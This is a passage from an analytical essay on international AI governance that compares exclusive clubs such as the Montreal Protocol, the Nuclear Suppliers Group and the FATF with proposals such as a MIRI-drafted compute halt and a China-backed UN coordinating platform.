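Members could bring in the rival by raising its loss from exclusion above 30 or lowering its loss from joining below 14. Higher penalties give the rival more reason to retaliate or build its own club. Reducing what it would lose by joining is safer, but members might have to exempt military projects or give the rival a vote on the rules, and either concession could weaken the protection the club was meant to provide.

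The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is probably the best example of a club that became universal. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987, and members agreed to ban trade in the chemicals with non-members. In 1990 they also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified. The members combined a trade penalty for staying out with financial help for poorer countries that joined. Their task was also much easier than governing AI, because a ban on refrigerants did not leave any country open to attack.

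Rivals can take part in the same export controls if the controls target someone else. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers began to coordinate their nuclear exports. China joined this Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The Western export-control group CoCom could not admit Soviet bloc countries because its purpose was to withhold technology from them. An AI club could include China if it aimed to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but not if its main purpose was to preserve a lead over China.

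A club can also shut out a rival it has already admitted. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began in 1989 with mainly Western members and admitted Russia in 2003. It suspended Russia in February 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine, not because of failures in Russian banking law. Many governments thought the decision justified, but it showed other states that following a club's rules may not protect them if they quarrel with its leading members over something else.

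Joining the club is easier when its standard allows different laws that achieve the same result. Turbov (2026) calls this functional equivalence in *Beyond the AI arms race* and uses transparency as an example. Asia-Pacific economies emphasise human approval before an AI system goes into use, Southeast Asian governments require officials to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. An auditor could accept all of these if people could examine and challenge the decisions. This flexibility would also make it easier for a hostile auditor to reject a rival's laws, so someone other than the club's leader would have to judge whether laws are equivalent.

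### A halt with every power inside

The most demanding of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and starts from the claim that building it with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The team also notes that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and asks how governments should respond even if the risk were "only" that high.

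One draft proposal would have the United States and China lead an agreement to stop large training runs. The main limit is 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Governments would have to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a typical rate of use, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the limit. The draft also bans some research into more efficient methods, because they could produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

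Under the proposed agreement, the two rivals would avoid war because neither would be building the system the other feared. They wouldn't have to trust each other, since inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them. The team behind the proposal acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and that technical progress could make it less effective.

A halt could also make cheating more valuable. One secret project may not put its owner far ahead when many companies are racing, but even a modest one could lead the world if everyone else has stopped. A government that suspected a secret project would have a strong reason to restart its own work or to attack. The low limit on clusters partly addresses this, because a cheater would take longer to catch up with the models that existed before the halt.

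The draft allows members to take what it calls "protective actions" against states that pursue superintelligence, whether or not those states have joined. Members would start with measures such as trade restrictions, but could eventually disable another country's chips or data centres. Like MAIM, the single regime could therefore end with an attack on a data centre. Under the draft, governments would at least share a definition of a violation and have inspectors to investigate it. But members would also be committed to confronting a nuclear-armed state that refused to stop, so the nuclear regime's problems with collective enforcement are very relevant.

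### China's case against exclusive groups

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use the technology. Science and Technology Daily made a similar argument in November 2026, saying that AI depends on open-source software and a division of labour among countries, and that a few states can't decide for everyone how to govern it.

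The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives a longer argument. It began to circulate more widely among researchers in November 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and most of the other contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes.

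The contributors object to rules written by "small cliques" and to "regional bloc arrangements" more generally. They argue that exclusive rules and technology blockades deepen distrust, which turns technical questions into political ones, and that governments then restrict the information others need to assess a risk or respond to a crisis. A dispute over an AI accident could escalate this way. But they offer little evidence for this sequence, and distrust may have led governments to form the exclusive groups in the first place.

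The proposed coordinating platform would sit under the United Nations, with a General Assembly mandate and some power to oversee compliance. Experts would discuss routine risks, and ministers or heads of government would handle the most serious ones. In an emergency, governments could jointly suspend risky experiments, stop the use of a model or freeze financial flows. The platform would also offer binding arbitration, and a country that broke the rules would damage its reputation.

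Damage to its reputation would probably not deter a government that believed a secret project would make it dominant. The contributors also recommend sharing technology with developing countries and managing chips by international agreement, which would weaken Washington's export controls. American officials would see this as a demand to give up their main source of leverage first and rely on inspections later. Gromyko proposed a similar sequence for atomic weapons in 1946, and this one would appeal to China for similar reasons.

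The World Internet Conference report describes China's plan for WAICO as a contribution to global governance. Since the United States now treats WAICO as a rival, China could make that claim more convincing by giving non-members access to WAICO's technical work or by accepting standards written by other bodies.

Turbov thinks governments need neither a single authority nor a choice between two camps. He and his co-researchers analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, and found them converging on similar aims, such as accountability, data protection and cooperation on security. This gives some support to the Carnegie Endowment's case for a regime complex. But official documents mostly record aims that are easy to endorse, and two governments that both favour accountability can still fight over access to chips.
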